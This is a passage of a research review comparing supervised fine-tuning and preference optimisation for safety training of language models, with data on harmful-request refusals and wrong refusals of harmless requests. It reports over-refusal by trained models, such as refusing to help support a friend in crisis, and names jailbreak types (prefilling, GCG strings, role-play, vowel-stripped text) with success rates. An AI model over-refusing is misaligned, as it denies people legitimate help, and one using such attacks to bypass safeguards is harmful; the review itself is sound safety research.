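For v2, the team increased the number of harmful prompts used to create refusals from 50 to 465 but kept the number of general examples the same. General examples fell from about 49% to 11% of the training data, and the model refused half of the harmless requests. Restoring their share in v3 fixed most of the problem. The model still made mistakes such as refusing to help someone support a friend in crisis, so v4 added helpful answers and repeated the best crisis examples.

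Those 135 extra examples halved the wrong refusals, much as 1,500 general examples had done in the previous round. This fits the evidence for using close look-alikes, although the 135 examples reduced wrong refusals by only four requests.

### How much general data?

The team next varied only the amount of general data, keeping the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers. They made six separate training runs, with general data as 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the mix.

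The model refused all 16 harmful requests when up to 30% of its training data was general, then 15, 14 and 15 at 40%, 50% and 60%. Wrong refusals fell from 11 of 34 at 10% general data to 3 at 40% and 2 at 50%, then rose to 4 at 60%. Menezes and colleagues judge the best balance to be at 40% to 50% general data, and recommend 40%.

The drop from 11 wrong refusals to 2 is large enough to take seriously, but the rise at 60% is too small. The v4 model had almost the same mix as the 50% run, yet it wrongly refused 4 harmless requests instead of 2. That difference is as large as the rise at 60%.

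The team's combined score, the harmonic mean of the safety rate and the share of harmless requests answered, also casts doubt on the knee. The score is 92.1 at 30% general data, 92.5 at 40% and 90.7 at 50%. Applying the same formula at 60% gives 90.9, slightly better than at 50%. Menezes and colleagues call the scan exploratory because it had one run per point and few test items.

Raising the share from 10% to 60% also increased the whole mix from about 2,000 examples to 4,500, so the scan cannot separate the effect of the proportion from that of more general training.

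The 40% to 50% figure also wouldn't carry over to a single-stage recipe. Manacá was trained on its safety mix after 291,223 instruction examples, and refusals made up only about 0.5% of the data across both stages. In the full WildJailbreak mixture, 20% of the examples were harmful requests with refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a training set of 300,000 conversations, with 10% of the prompts from safety datasets, roughly the same ratio as in the open recipe Tulu 3. A percentage is of little use unless we know what else the model was trained on and how many of the "safety" examples are refusals.

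### The final test

For the final comparison, the team tested v4 and four other Portuguese models on an expanded set of 218 harmful and 184 harmless requests. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals for each rate.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Manacá v4 | 97.2% [94.1–98.7] | 9.2% [5.8–14.3] |
| Tucano2-Qwen 1.5B | 70.6% [64.3–76.3] | 9.2% [5.8–14.3] |
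| Tucano 1.1B | 15.1% [11.0–20.5] | 14.1% [9.8–19.9] |
| Tucano 2.4B | 14.7% [10.6–20.0] | 21.2% [15.9–27.7] |
| TeenyTinyLlama 460M | 3.2% [1.6–6.5] | 5.4% [3.0–9.7] |

Manacá's safety advantage is far too large to be due to chance. An automatic check counted six harmful requests as not refused, but the team read the answers and found four refusals in unusual words and only one real failure. Manacá's over-refusal rate differed significantly only from Tucano 2.4B's. Manacá and Tucano2-Qwen each wrongly refused 17 requests, but the requests were entirely different, so models with equal rates can cause quite different problems for users.

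The comparison supports the recipe as a whole, but it doesn't show which mix of examples is best, because the other models came from different developers with different training. The evidence also comes from one small model in one language. A larger model might need fewer look-alikes to learn the same boundary, or might lose abilities that Manacá never had. Manacá scored around chance on three multiple-choice exams before and after safety training, so they could hardly have shown a loss, but its strict instruction-following fell from 27.8% to 22.2%. The final model may still refuse to help someone support a friend in crisis.

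### Learning from unsafe answers

Lu and colleagues do without safe answers altogether, because the second loss in their method pushes the model away from harmful ones. For one harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$, it is

$$L_{\text{EMD}} = -\sum_t \Big\lVert e(y_t) - \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, e(v) \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $e(v)$ is the embedding of token $v$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, scaled to length 1. The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary and gives the average embedding of the model's predictions. The loss falls as that average moves away from the embedding of the harmful token $y_t$. EMD stands for earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The formula is a substitute that takes less compute than the exact distance.

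Suppose the next token in the harmful answer is "poison", and the model predicts "poison" with probability 0.5, "toxin" with 0.4 and "sorry" with 0.1. Let their embeddings be (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The loss at this token is about −0.15. Moving the 0.5 from "poison" to "toxin" lowers it to −0.49, but moving it to "sorry" lowers it to −1.17. A loss that only made "poison" less likely would fall by the same amount in both cases.

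The new loss needs very little safety data. Trained with it on 100 harmful answers, Llama 7B gave 5 harmful responses across four test sets, compared with 80 after plain SFT on 100 safe answers in the style of Bianchi and colleagues. With 1,000 examples, the gap narrowed to 0 against 14. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain SFT did slightly better, with 1 harmful response against 4 for the new loss.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, training on safety data without refusals did not improve the balance between safety and over-refusal. As the models became safer, they refused more of XSTest's safe prompts, following the same curve as models trained on refusals. A model can therefore learn to over-refuse without seeing a refusal in its safety data. Stock refusals can still make over-refusal worse, as Kim and Kim found, but they are not its only cause.

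Look-alikes worked well elsewhere, but here they made Llama 7B less safe. Lu and colleagues added 3,335 harmless requests containing the same alarming words, with helpful answers from another model. When they increased the weight of the second loss to compensate, Llama 7B sometimes answered in languages other than English. They suspect the machine-written data was poor, but WildJailbreak's examples were machine-written too. A likelier reason is that the look-alikes gave the model helpful answers to imitate, while the data contained no examples of good responses to harmful requests.

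Only part of this method is SFT, because the general data gives the model answers to imitate but the second loss does not. The method is not standard preference optimisation either, since no harmful answer is paired with a preferred alternative. The plain SFT runs in the same comparison are better evidence that imitation can be enough. After training on 1,000 safe answers, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each gave only one harmful response across the four test sets.

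## Does adding preference optimisation improve on supervised fine-tuning in direct comparisons?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make a model much safer by itself. In comparisons since 2024, adding preference training often improved safety or reduced needless refusals. But it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the preference loss, because preference training usually came with other changes, such as more safety data or extra training. An ideal test would train copies of one model on the same prompts for the same time and change only the loss.

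### Early comparisons found little gain in safety

Aakanksha and colleagues started from a version of Aya 23 8B that already followed instructions. Their main dataset had 35,457 examples in six languages, about 15% of them on safety. They trained one copy of the model with SFT on the preferred answers, another with DPO alone, and a third with SFT followed by DPO. GPT-4 and human raters judged answers to a sample of harmful prompts, and GPT-4 compared each model's answers to ordinary prompts with the starting model's.

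| Training | Harmful answers according to GPT-4 (%) | Harmful answers according to people (%) | Wins against the starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 56.7 | – |
| SFT | 11.2 | 25.6 | 67.4 |
| DPO only | 22.3 | 38.3 | 48 |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.4 | 30.5 | 71 |

On this sample, adding DPO to SFT made the model slightly more helpful and slightly less safe. On the full set of human-written harmful prompts, the two models were about equally safe. The SFT model gave harmful answers to 12.6% of the prompts about universally recognised harms, and the model trained with SFT and DPO to 12.9%. When the safety data covered only culturally specific harms, such as slurs against a local minority, DPO reduced the rate for universal harms from 11.0% to 8.0%. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by DPO gives the best balance, but with their main dataset the advantage was in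 general helpfulness.

The comparison is fairly well matched, since the SFT model trained until it stopped improving. But the DPO model may have been undertrained, because its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was a hundredth of the one that *How I Aligned Your Model* later used for DPO. The team also ran no over-refusal tests, so they would have missed any benefit there.

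In one of their control runs, the model imitated a randomly chosen answer from each pair instead of the preferred one. Its safety results were worse by 7.4% with the main dataset and by 12.2% with safety data alone. Some of the benefit of preference data therefore comes from choosing which answer to imitate, and SFT can get that benefit without a preference loss.

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) ran a similar comparison on OPT-350M with HH-RLHF, the same small model and dataset as in the *ORPO* pilot study. SFT updated all the model's parameters over two passes through the data. DPO had one pass and trained only small LoRA matrices, because the free computing service Pant used could not handle more. A reward model scored each model's answers to 50 harmful and 50 ordinary prompts.

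| Training | Harmless answers, of 50 | Helpful answers, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 11 |
| SFT | 24 | 28 |
| DPO only | 18 | 23 |
| SFT, then DPO | 22 | 33 |

Pant's abstract calls the combination the best on every measure, but SFT alone gave two more harmless answers. With 50 prompts, neither that difference nor the five extra helpful answers is strong evidence. The four models' average scores on harmful prompts were almost the same, between −3.52 and −3.68.

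The scoring has problems too. Pant chose the cut-off for a harmless answer after looking at outputs, and empty or irrelevant answers also received low scores, so the "harmful" label partly reflects poor quality. Pant also found many training pairs in which the chosen answer was about as harmful as the rejected one. DPO could teach the model little about safety from those pairs, and SFT would have trained it to imitate some harmful answers. We can conclude little about DPO from this result, except that one low-compute pass over noisy pairs is not enough to make a small model safe.

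### An SFT baseline without safety data

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) found much larger gains in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They started with LLaMA-7B after SFT on general instructions, then trained copies with DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO (which adds a preference term to the SFT loss). They trained these copies on general preference data plus 10,796 safety examples, each pairing a safe answer with an unsafe one. A language model judged the results and agreed with human raters on safety 98.4% of the time.

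The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model accepted. The training data came from the same source as the PKU-SafeRLHF test, while BeaverTails and DataAdvisor tested how well safety carried over to other prompts. For "Best of 16", the SFT model wrote 16 answers and PPO's reward model picked one, with no further training.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
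| SFT | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| Best of 16 | 13.3 | 54.0 | 88.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |

The SFT model had never trained on the safety data. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge this and call the setup non-standard. The large gap between SFT and DPO therefore combines the effect of the loss with that of seeing safety data at all. A fair baseline would have been fine-tuned on the safe answers from the same pairs used for DPO.

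The differences between the preference methods are more informative, because all four started from the same model and used the same data. ORPO, whose loss includes direct imitation of the chosen answers, generalised worst, and Janiak and colleagues suspect the imitation is responsible. If so, an SFT model trained on the same safe answers might also have done worse than DPO on unfamiliar prompts, but nobody trained one. The methods also used different learning rates, which could account for part of the gap.

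The best-of-16 results suggest that the SFT model seldom wrote a safe answer for the reward model to choose. Even with more random sampling, which makes the 16 answers more varied, best-of-16 accepted 73.9% of the DataAdvisor requests. The reward model could evidently recognise safe answers, because the PPO model trained with it accepted only 2.0% under the same sampling.

None of the models refused more than 2.2% of ordinary requests in the less random runs. Ordinary requests rarely resemble harmful ones, so this test would probably miss the false refusals that XSTest measures. Janiak and colleagues saw false refusals rise steeply during PPO training when the model drifted too far from its starting point, and they set the KL penalty to prevent this.

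### DPO on the model's own answers

*How I Aligned Your Model* tests DPO more fairly, because its SFT stage already included a lot of safety data. To build the dataset, MSafeTemp, the team replaced the dangerous words in harmful requests with slots and translated the remaining text. They then filled the slots with harmful words to make new attacks, and with harmless words to make closely matched requests that a model should answer. The main test set covers 60 languages and comes from HarmBench, while the training data comes from a different source.

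After SFT, each model answered the safety prompts several times, and a judge sorted the answers into pairs. For harmful requests, each pair contained a refusal and an unsafe answer, both given without special instructions. For harmless requests, the chosen answer was helpful and the rejected one was a refusal. If the model never refused a harmless request on its own, the team used a special instruction to get a refusal. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model produced 58,272 pairs, 53,184 of them for harmless requests. Few harmful requests yielded pairs because the model almost never complied with them after SFT.

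The results only partly match what the preference data would suggest. More than 90% of the pairs teach the model to answer harmless requests, so one would expect DPO to reduce over-refusal and leave attack success about the same. Each cell shows the percentage before safety training, after SFT, and after both SFT and DPO.

| Starting model | Harmful requests answered | Matched harmless requests refused | OR-Bench requests refused |
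|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, base | 14.2 → 3.3 → 1.5 | 1.6 → 13.5 → 7.7 | 2.1 → 15.0 → 23.7 |
| Apertus 8B Instruct | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 82.6 → 27.4 → 34.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 52.5 → 26.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 4.6 → 35.7 → 24.8 |

DPO reduced refusals of the matched harmless requests in every model. Attack success stayed flat for Llama but fell by about half for Apertus and a third for Olmo. For both instruct models, the 95% confidence intervals after SFT and after DPO do not overlap. A second test set in 44 languages shows the same pattern, with drops from 2.3% to 0.5% for Apertus Instruct and from 1.5% to 0.8% for Olmo, and no real change for Llama. Still, SFT had already achieved most of the safety gain, and the further drop was about two percentage points at most.

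DPO did not reduce over-refusal for every kind of request. On OR-Bench, refusals rose after DPO in both Apertus rows and in Olmo. The team estimates that about 20% of these prompts are actually harmful, so some of the new refusals may be correct, but that cannot explain all of Olmo's 23-point rise. The preference pairs seem to have taught the models to answer requests like those in the pairs, much as harmless look-alikes in SFT data help mainly with requests near the boundary they illustrate.

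The effect also depended on the SFT data. In some runs, the team trained the Apertus base model only on safety prompts and their harmless counterparts, without the general instruction data. DPO then reduced attack success from 3.0% to 0.8% but hardly changed over-refusal (12.5% to 12.2%), which is nearly the opposite of the expected result.

Other judges support the main findings. Two models from a different family re-judged 5,000 answers from Apertus and Llama. Both assessed harm, and one also assessed over-refusal. Over-refusal still fell after DPO for both Apertus and Llama. Both judges found that attack success fell for Apertus, but they disagreed on whether it rose or fell for Llama. The absolute over-refusal rates are probably overestimates, because human raters agreed only 65% of the time that a request was harmless, and most of the extra refusals after SFT were partial or hedged answers.

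It is unclear whether the preference comparison caused the improvement. DPO gave the models three more passes over tens of thousands of prompts, and its loss included a small SFT term for the chosen answers. Most of those answers were helpful replies to harmless requests. More SFT on those replies might also have helped, as a few extra helpful answers did for Manacá, a model on which three attempts at DPO had failed. The comparison lacks a control run that continues SFT on the chosen answers alone.

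Apertus Instruct's score on school maths problems fell from 63.3% to 50.3% after SFT. DPO recovered very little of that loss, bringing the score to 51.4%.

### ORPO against SFT from the same base models

Most of these comparisons add a preference stage after SFT. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, instead trained base models directly with either SFT or ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation. ORPO combines imitation and comparison in one stage and needs no frozen reference model. Its loss is

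$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)}$$

As in DPO, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected answers. $p(y)$ is the model's probability for an answer, averaged per token so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second term shrinks as the odds of the chosen answer grow relative to the odds of the rejected one. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 in this experiment.

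In the phishing example, the SFT loss was 0.51 once the refusal had probability 0.6, however the model divided the remaining 0.4 between the phishing email and the harmless explanation. ORPO's loss does depend on that division. If we treat each answer as one token, the refusal's odds are $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. If the email has probability 0.35, its odds are 0.54 and ORPO's second term, before weighting, is 0.31. If the email has probability 0.05, its odds are 0.05 and the term is 0.03. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total losses are 0.54 and 0.51, so moving probability from the email to the explanation lowers the loss slightly, though most of the loss still comes from imitating the refusal.

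Nguyen and colleagues compared three methods on three base models, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. The first, SFT, used 16,000 general requests from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The second was SFT on the same prompts with added reasoning from GPT-4o about whether each request was safe, which the model learned to write before its answer. For example, when asked where to buy a can of Coke, the trained Gemma model first writes that the question is safe. The third, ORPO, used 11,179 BeaverTails prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

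The tests used WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, 420 StrongREJECT prompts (60 requests, each in seven forms) and XSTest's safe prompts. All results are percentages.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks succeeded | StrongREJECT attacks succeeded | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
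| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO had the lowest attack success for every model on both tests, although its lead over SFT with reasoning on StrongREJECT was negligible for Qwen. This contradicts a summary in the paper's appendix, which attributes the strongest reduction to SFT with reasoning. ORPO also refused far fewer safe prompts than plain SFT did with Llama and Qwen. For Gemma, the 4.4-point difference in over-refusal is too small to be meaningful, because when Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice on 256 other harmless prompts, 18 of its answers (7%) switched from refusing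 to complying.

Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that a preference loss can beat SFT on safety and over-refusal together. But the training data were not matched. ORPO was trained on almost three times as many safety prompts as SFT, and Nguyen and colleagues do not state whether it was also trained on the Alpaca requests. If it was not, safety prompts made up all of its training data instead of a fifth. The extra safety data could explain part of the drop in attack success, especially since the preference term had such a small weight. It explains the lower over-refusal less convincingly, because more safety data and less general data usually raise refusals.

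The SFT baseline was also weak, refusing 36% to 62% of XSTest's safe prompts. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Llama 2 7B refused 8.8% of those prompts and answered 1.7% of WildJailbreak's disguised attacks after SFT on a mix that included harmless prompts resembling harmful ones. Both rates are lower than those of all three ORPO models. The attack results are not strictly comparable, because that model was trained on WildJailbreak data, but it was not trained on XSTest. Better training examples may therefore have helped more than changing the loss function.

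SFT with reasoning supports the same conclusion. Without preference comparisons, it reduced Gemma's over-refusal from 36.0% to 0.8% and lowered attack success on StrongREJECT in all three models. On WildJailbreak it barely improved on plain SFT, possibly because the reasoning itself can be wrong. In one case, Llama's reasoning classified a request for coded political disinformation as merely creative writing, and the model complied. Writing out the reasoning also makes answers longer, so they take more compute to generate.

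ORPO may have reduced general knowledge. On 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama scored 35.5% after SFT and 28.5% after ORPO. Gemma scored 53% to 55% after SFT and 45% to 48% after ORPO. These scores are noisy, though, since two runs of the Qwen ORPO model that should have been equivalent scored 49.5% and 57.0%.

### How the trained models compute refusal

Nguyen and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a block called an MLP then transforms the information at each token. At any layer, the difference between the model's average activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones gives a refusal direction, which is roughly the pattern that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers.

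In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one after SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning. Adding reasoning therefore changed how the model represents refusal more than adding a preference term did, even though ORPO reduced successful WildJailbreak attacks far more.

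A direction only shows a correlation, so the team then tested which parts cause refusals. They ran a harmful prompt, replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a harmless prompt, and measured the effect as

$$\Delta = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{harmful}}}{D_{\text{harmless}} - D_{\text{harmful}}}$$

where $D$ is the model's preference for starting with a refusal over starting with a compliant answer. A value of 1 means that this single replacement made the model react as it does to the harmless prompt, and 0 means that it had no effect. A negative value means that the replacement made refusal more likely, so the component had been holding refusal back.

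In Llama, the strongest component after SFT was one attention head in layer 30, with a value of −0.33. It weakened to −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. One late MLP dominated after SFT with reasoning, at 0.90, whereas the effect was spread over several MLPs after ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that reliance on attention heads, which react to particular wordings, made the SFT model vulnerable to attacks that reframe a request. Role-play prompts succeeded against that model 65% of the time, while the ORPO model blocked nearly all of them.

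This explanation is plausible for Llama but does not give a general rule about training methods. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly over many components, yet the SFT model failed on roughly 50% to 60% of the reframed requests and the ORPO model failed on none. In Qwen, MLPs mattered most after all three methods. Qwen's remaining weakness was encoded text, and 18.3% of harmful requests with the vowels removed got through even after ORPO. Each attack type had only 60 prompts, and the team did not alter the Llama circuit to check whether it caused the role-play failures.

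A further experiment suggests that some of ORPO's over-refusal is unnecessary for safety. Nguyen and colleagues shifted the Gemma ORPO model's internal activity away from the refusal direction while it answered. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, and attack success on a sample of WildJailbreak rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. Similar steering of Qwen's SFT model cut refusals of safe prompts from 63.6% to 44.0% but raised attack success more, from 31.2% to 39.6%.

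### What preference training changed in each study

| Study | Preference training compared with SFT | What improved | How well matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aakanksha and colleagues | DPO after SFT | Neither: no consistent change in safety, over-refusal not tested | Fairly well, but DPO took very small training steps |
| Pant | DPO after SFT | Neither: no clear change in safety, over-refusal not tested | Poorly: DPO had half the passes and few trainable parameters |
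| Janiak and colleagues | DPO, PPO, KTO or ORPO after SFT | Safety; over-refusal tested only on ordinary requests, and low throughout | Poorly: the SFT model saw no safety data |
| *How I Aligned Your Model* | DPO after SFT, on the model's own answers | Both for Apertus and Olmo, over-refusal only for Llama; OR-Bench refusals rose for Apertus 8B and Olmo | Partly: same safety prompts, but no control with equal extra SFT |
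| Nguyen and colleagues | ORPO instead of SFT | Both for Llama and Qwen, safety only for Gemma | Partly: same base models and settings, but ORPO saw more safety prompts |

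## Why can preference optimisation help, do nothing or do harm?

Preference training improved safety in some of these comparisons, changed little in others and failed to make Manacá refuse. The DPO loss allows all of these results because it rewards a wider gap between two particular answers and has no term for the other answers the model might write.

### What DPO adds to SFT

A training step moves the parameters along the negative gradient $-\nabla L$, the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For SFT on the chosen answer $y_w$, that direction is $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, so the step makes the answer more likely.

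For DPO, let $m = \beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]$ be the margin between the two answers, so that the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Since the reference model is frozen, the margin changes only through the trained model's own log-probabilities. Multiplying the two parts gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues report:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

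The first term in the brackets is the SFT step. DPO adds the second term, which pushes the model away from the rejected answer, and multiplies both by the weight $\sigma(-m)$. The weight starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 if the rejected answer becomes more likely relative to the chosen one, and falls towards 0 as the chosen answer becomes relatively more likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make a model's output degenerate.

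DPO can therefore help where SFT has left a harmful answer fairly likely, because it pushes that answer down directly.

### How the loss can fall while the good answer becomes less likely

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives both answers a log-probability of −10.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −10 | −12 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −10 | −20 |
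| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.371 |
| SFT loss on the chosen answer | 10 | 12 |

After training, $\Delta(y_w) = -2$ and $\Delta(y_l) = -10$, so the margin is $0.1 \times 8 = 0.8$ and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0.8) = 0.371$. By this measure training has gone well, but the chosen answer is now about seven times less likely. The loss would also be 0.371 if $\Delta(y_w)$ had risen to 2 and $\Delta(y_l)$ had fallen to −6.

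The lost probability has to go to other answers. It might go to a harmless refusal in different words, a harmful answer other than the rejected one, or nonsense. The training loss is the same in each case.

The example also shows how a perfect training margin can leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A log-probability of −10 is about 0.0045%, so the two answers together start with less than 0.01% of the probability. Whole sentences normally have such low probabilities because a reply can be worded in so many ways. DPO can separate the two answers completely while the model keeps writing replies from the other 99.99%. This may be what happened to Manacá, which ranked nearly every training pair correctly but still did not refuse. Once the margin is wide, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is close to zero, so these pairs have almost no further effect.

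*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences (2026)* describes a general tendency for DPO to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer towards zero.

### When refusal training reduces refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answers' probability. They showed that it can occur even with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

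In their explanation, a model scores each possible next token by multiplying its internal state by that token's vector. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the vectors are single numbers: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". The difference is $-1 - (-2) = +1$, so the state moves in the positive direction. Each unit of movement lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, but raises that of "Yes" by 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains most. Real training also changes the token vectors, which this example ignores.

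Razin and colleagues then tried to strengthen refusals in two instruct models. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, and a judge labelled each one a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

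| Model | Refusal rate before DPO (%) | Refusal rate after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B Instruct | 80.5 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4 | 33.4 |

These rates are for the training prompts, but refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The data contained only unsafe prompts, so the loss of safety did not come from training the models to be more helpful on harmless ones.

Similar pairs caused most of the damage. To find them, Razin and colleagues added up the model's internal states over the tokens of each answer, giving $h_w$ for the chosen answer and $h_l$ for the rejected one, and computed

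$$\text{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l \rangle - \lVert h_w \rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. A high score marks a pair that looks similar to the model. On general preference data, this score correctly predicted which groups of pairs would lower the chosen answers' probability most, while a simple comparison of the wording did not.

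Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusals further. Training on human-labelled pairs of answers from various models also avoided displacement. The problem therefore came largely from the choice of pairs. *How I Aligned Your Model* found no such loss of safety from DPO on a model's own answers. It paired a refusal with an unsafe answer for every harmful request and added a small SFT term.

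### Putting SFT back into the loss

Preference optimisation can lower the probability of the chosen answer, and the most direct fix is to add an SFT term to the loss. *SLIME (2026)* adds $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which is the SFT loss on the chosen answer with weight $\lambda$.

The weight $\lambda$ on the SFT loss has to be large enough that training doesn't favour making the chosen answer less likely. In the worked example, a change that makes the chosen answer less likely lowers the combined DPO and SFT loss from 1.69 to 1.57 when $\lambda = 0.1$, but raises it from 2.69 to 2.77 when $\lambda = 0.2$.

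Zhao, Cai and colleagues drop the comparison altogether. Their dual-objective loss, DOOR, trains on refusals with SFT and penalises harmful answers separately:

$$L_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, y_{l,<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\big(-\beta \Delta(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_{l,<k}$ is the opening of a harmful answer, cut at a random point, so the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to give one. The penalty fades as the harmful answer becomes less likely, but the SFT term keeps its full weight however wide the gap is. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most in a refusal, such as "cannot", which it can identify by comparing a DPO-trained model with the reference model.

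The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, in percent. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer. GCG adds a computer-optimised string to the request. HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Training | Prefilling attacks succeeded | GCG attacks succeeded | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 30.7 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| SFT | 7.1 | 14.3 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
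| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 57.3 | 44.0 |

All four trained models learned from harmful openings, so this is a fairer test of SFT than most. SFT alone accounts for most of DOOR's advantage over DPO on prefilling. On GCG, however, SFT was no better than DPO, and adding the penalty on harmful answers lowered attack success by five points. Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern on both attacks. The penalty therefore adds some protection beyond imitation, but the experiment does not show that it has to involve comparing preferred and rejected answers.

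The DPO model also gave safe tokens a lower probability after a harmful opening than the original model did, which is consistent with likelihood displacement. The XSTest figures are harder to interpret. Zhao, Cai and colleagues describe them as refusals of harmless requests, but about 40% is surprisingly high for an untrained starting point. Unsafe prompts make up 44% of the full XSTest set, so the figures may include some refusals of unsafe prompts.

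### Balanced DPO

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the comparison but change the strength of its two sides. For each answer, they estimate how much seeing the request reduces the model's uncertainty about the reply. This quantity is the mutual information, $I$. Their method, B-DPO, multiplies $\Delta(y_w)$ by $\lambda_w$ and $\Delta(y_l)$ by $\lambda_l$, where

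$$\lambda_w = \frac{2 I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2 I_w^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}$$

If $I_w = 2$, $I_l = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, the setting used in the experiments, the chosen answer gets a weight of 0.52 and the rejected answer gets 1.48. Another factor keeps the overall strength of training close to that of ordinary DPO.

B-DPO has almost the opposite effect to adding an SFT term. For unsafe requests, the safe answer usually had the higher mutual information, so B-DPO trains the model less strongly towards the refusal and more strongly away from the harmful answer.

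The reason for doing this came from an experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, who split their preference pairs by whether the two responses had similar or very different mutual information. DPO produced larger margins on the very different pairs, but training on the similar pairs gave slightly safer models. For Mistral 7B, the difference was 1.28% on StrongREJECT and 4% on XSTest's unsafe prompts.

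On StrongREJECT, B-DPO improved on ordinary DPO by 3 to 8 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received a safe response.

| Model | Before training | DPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 80.5 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 47.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 |
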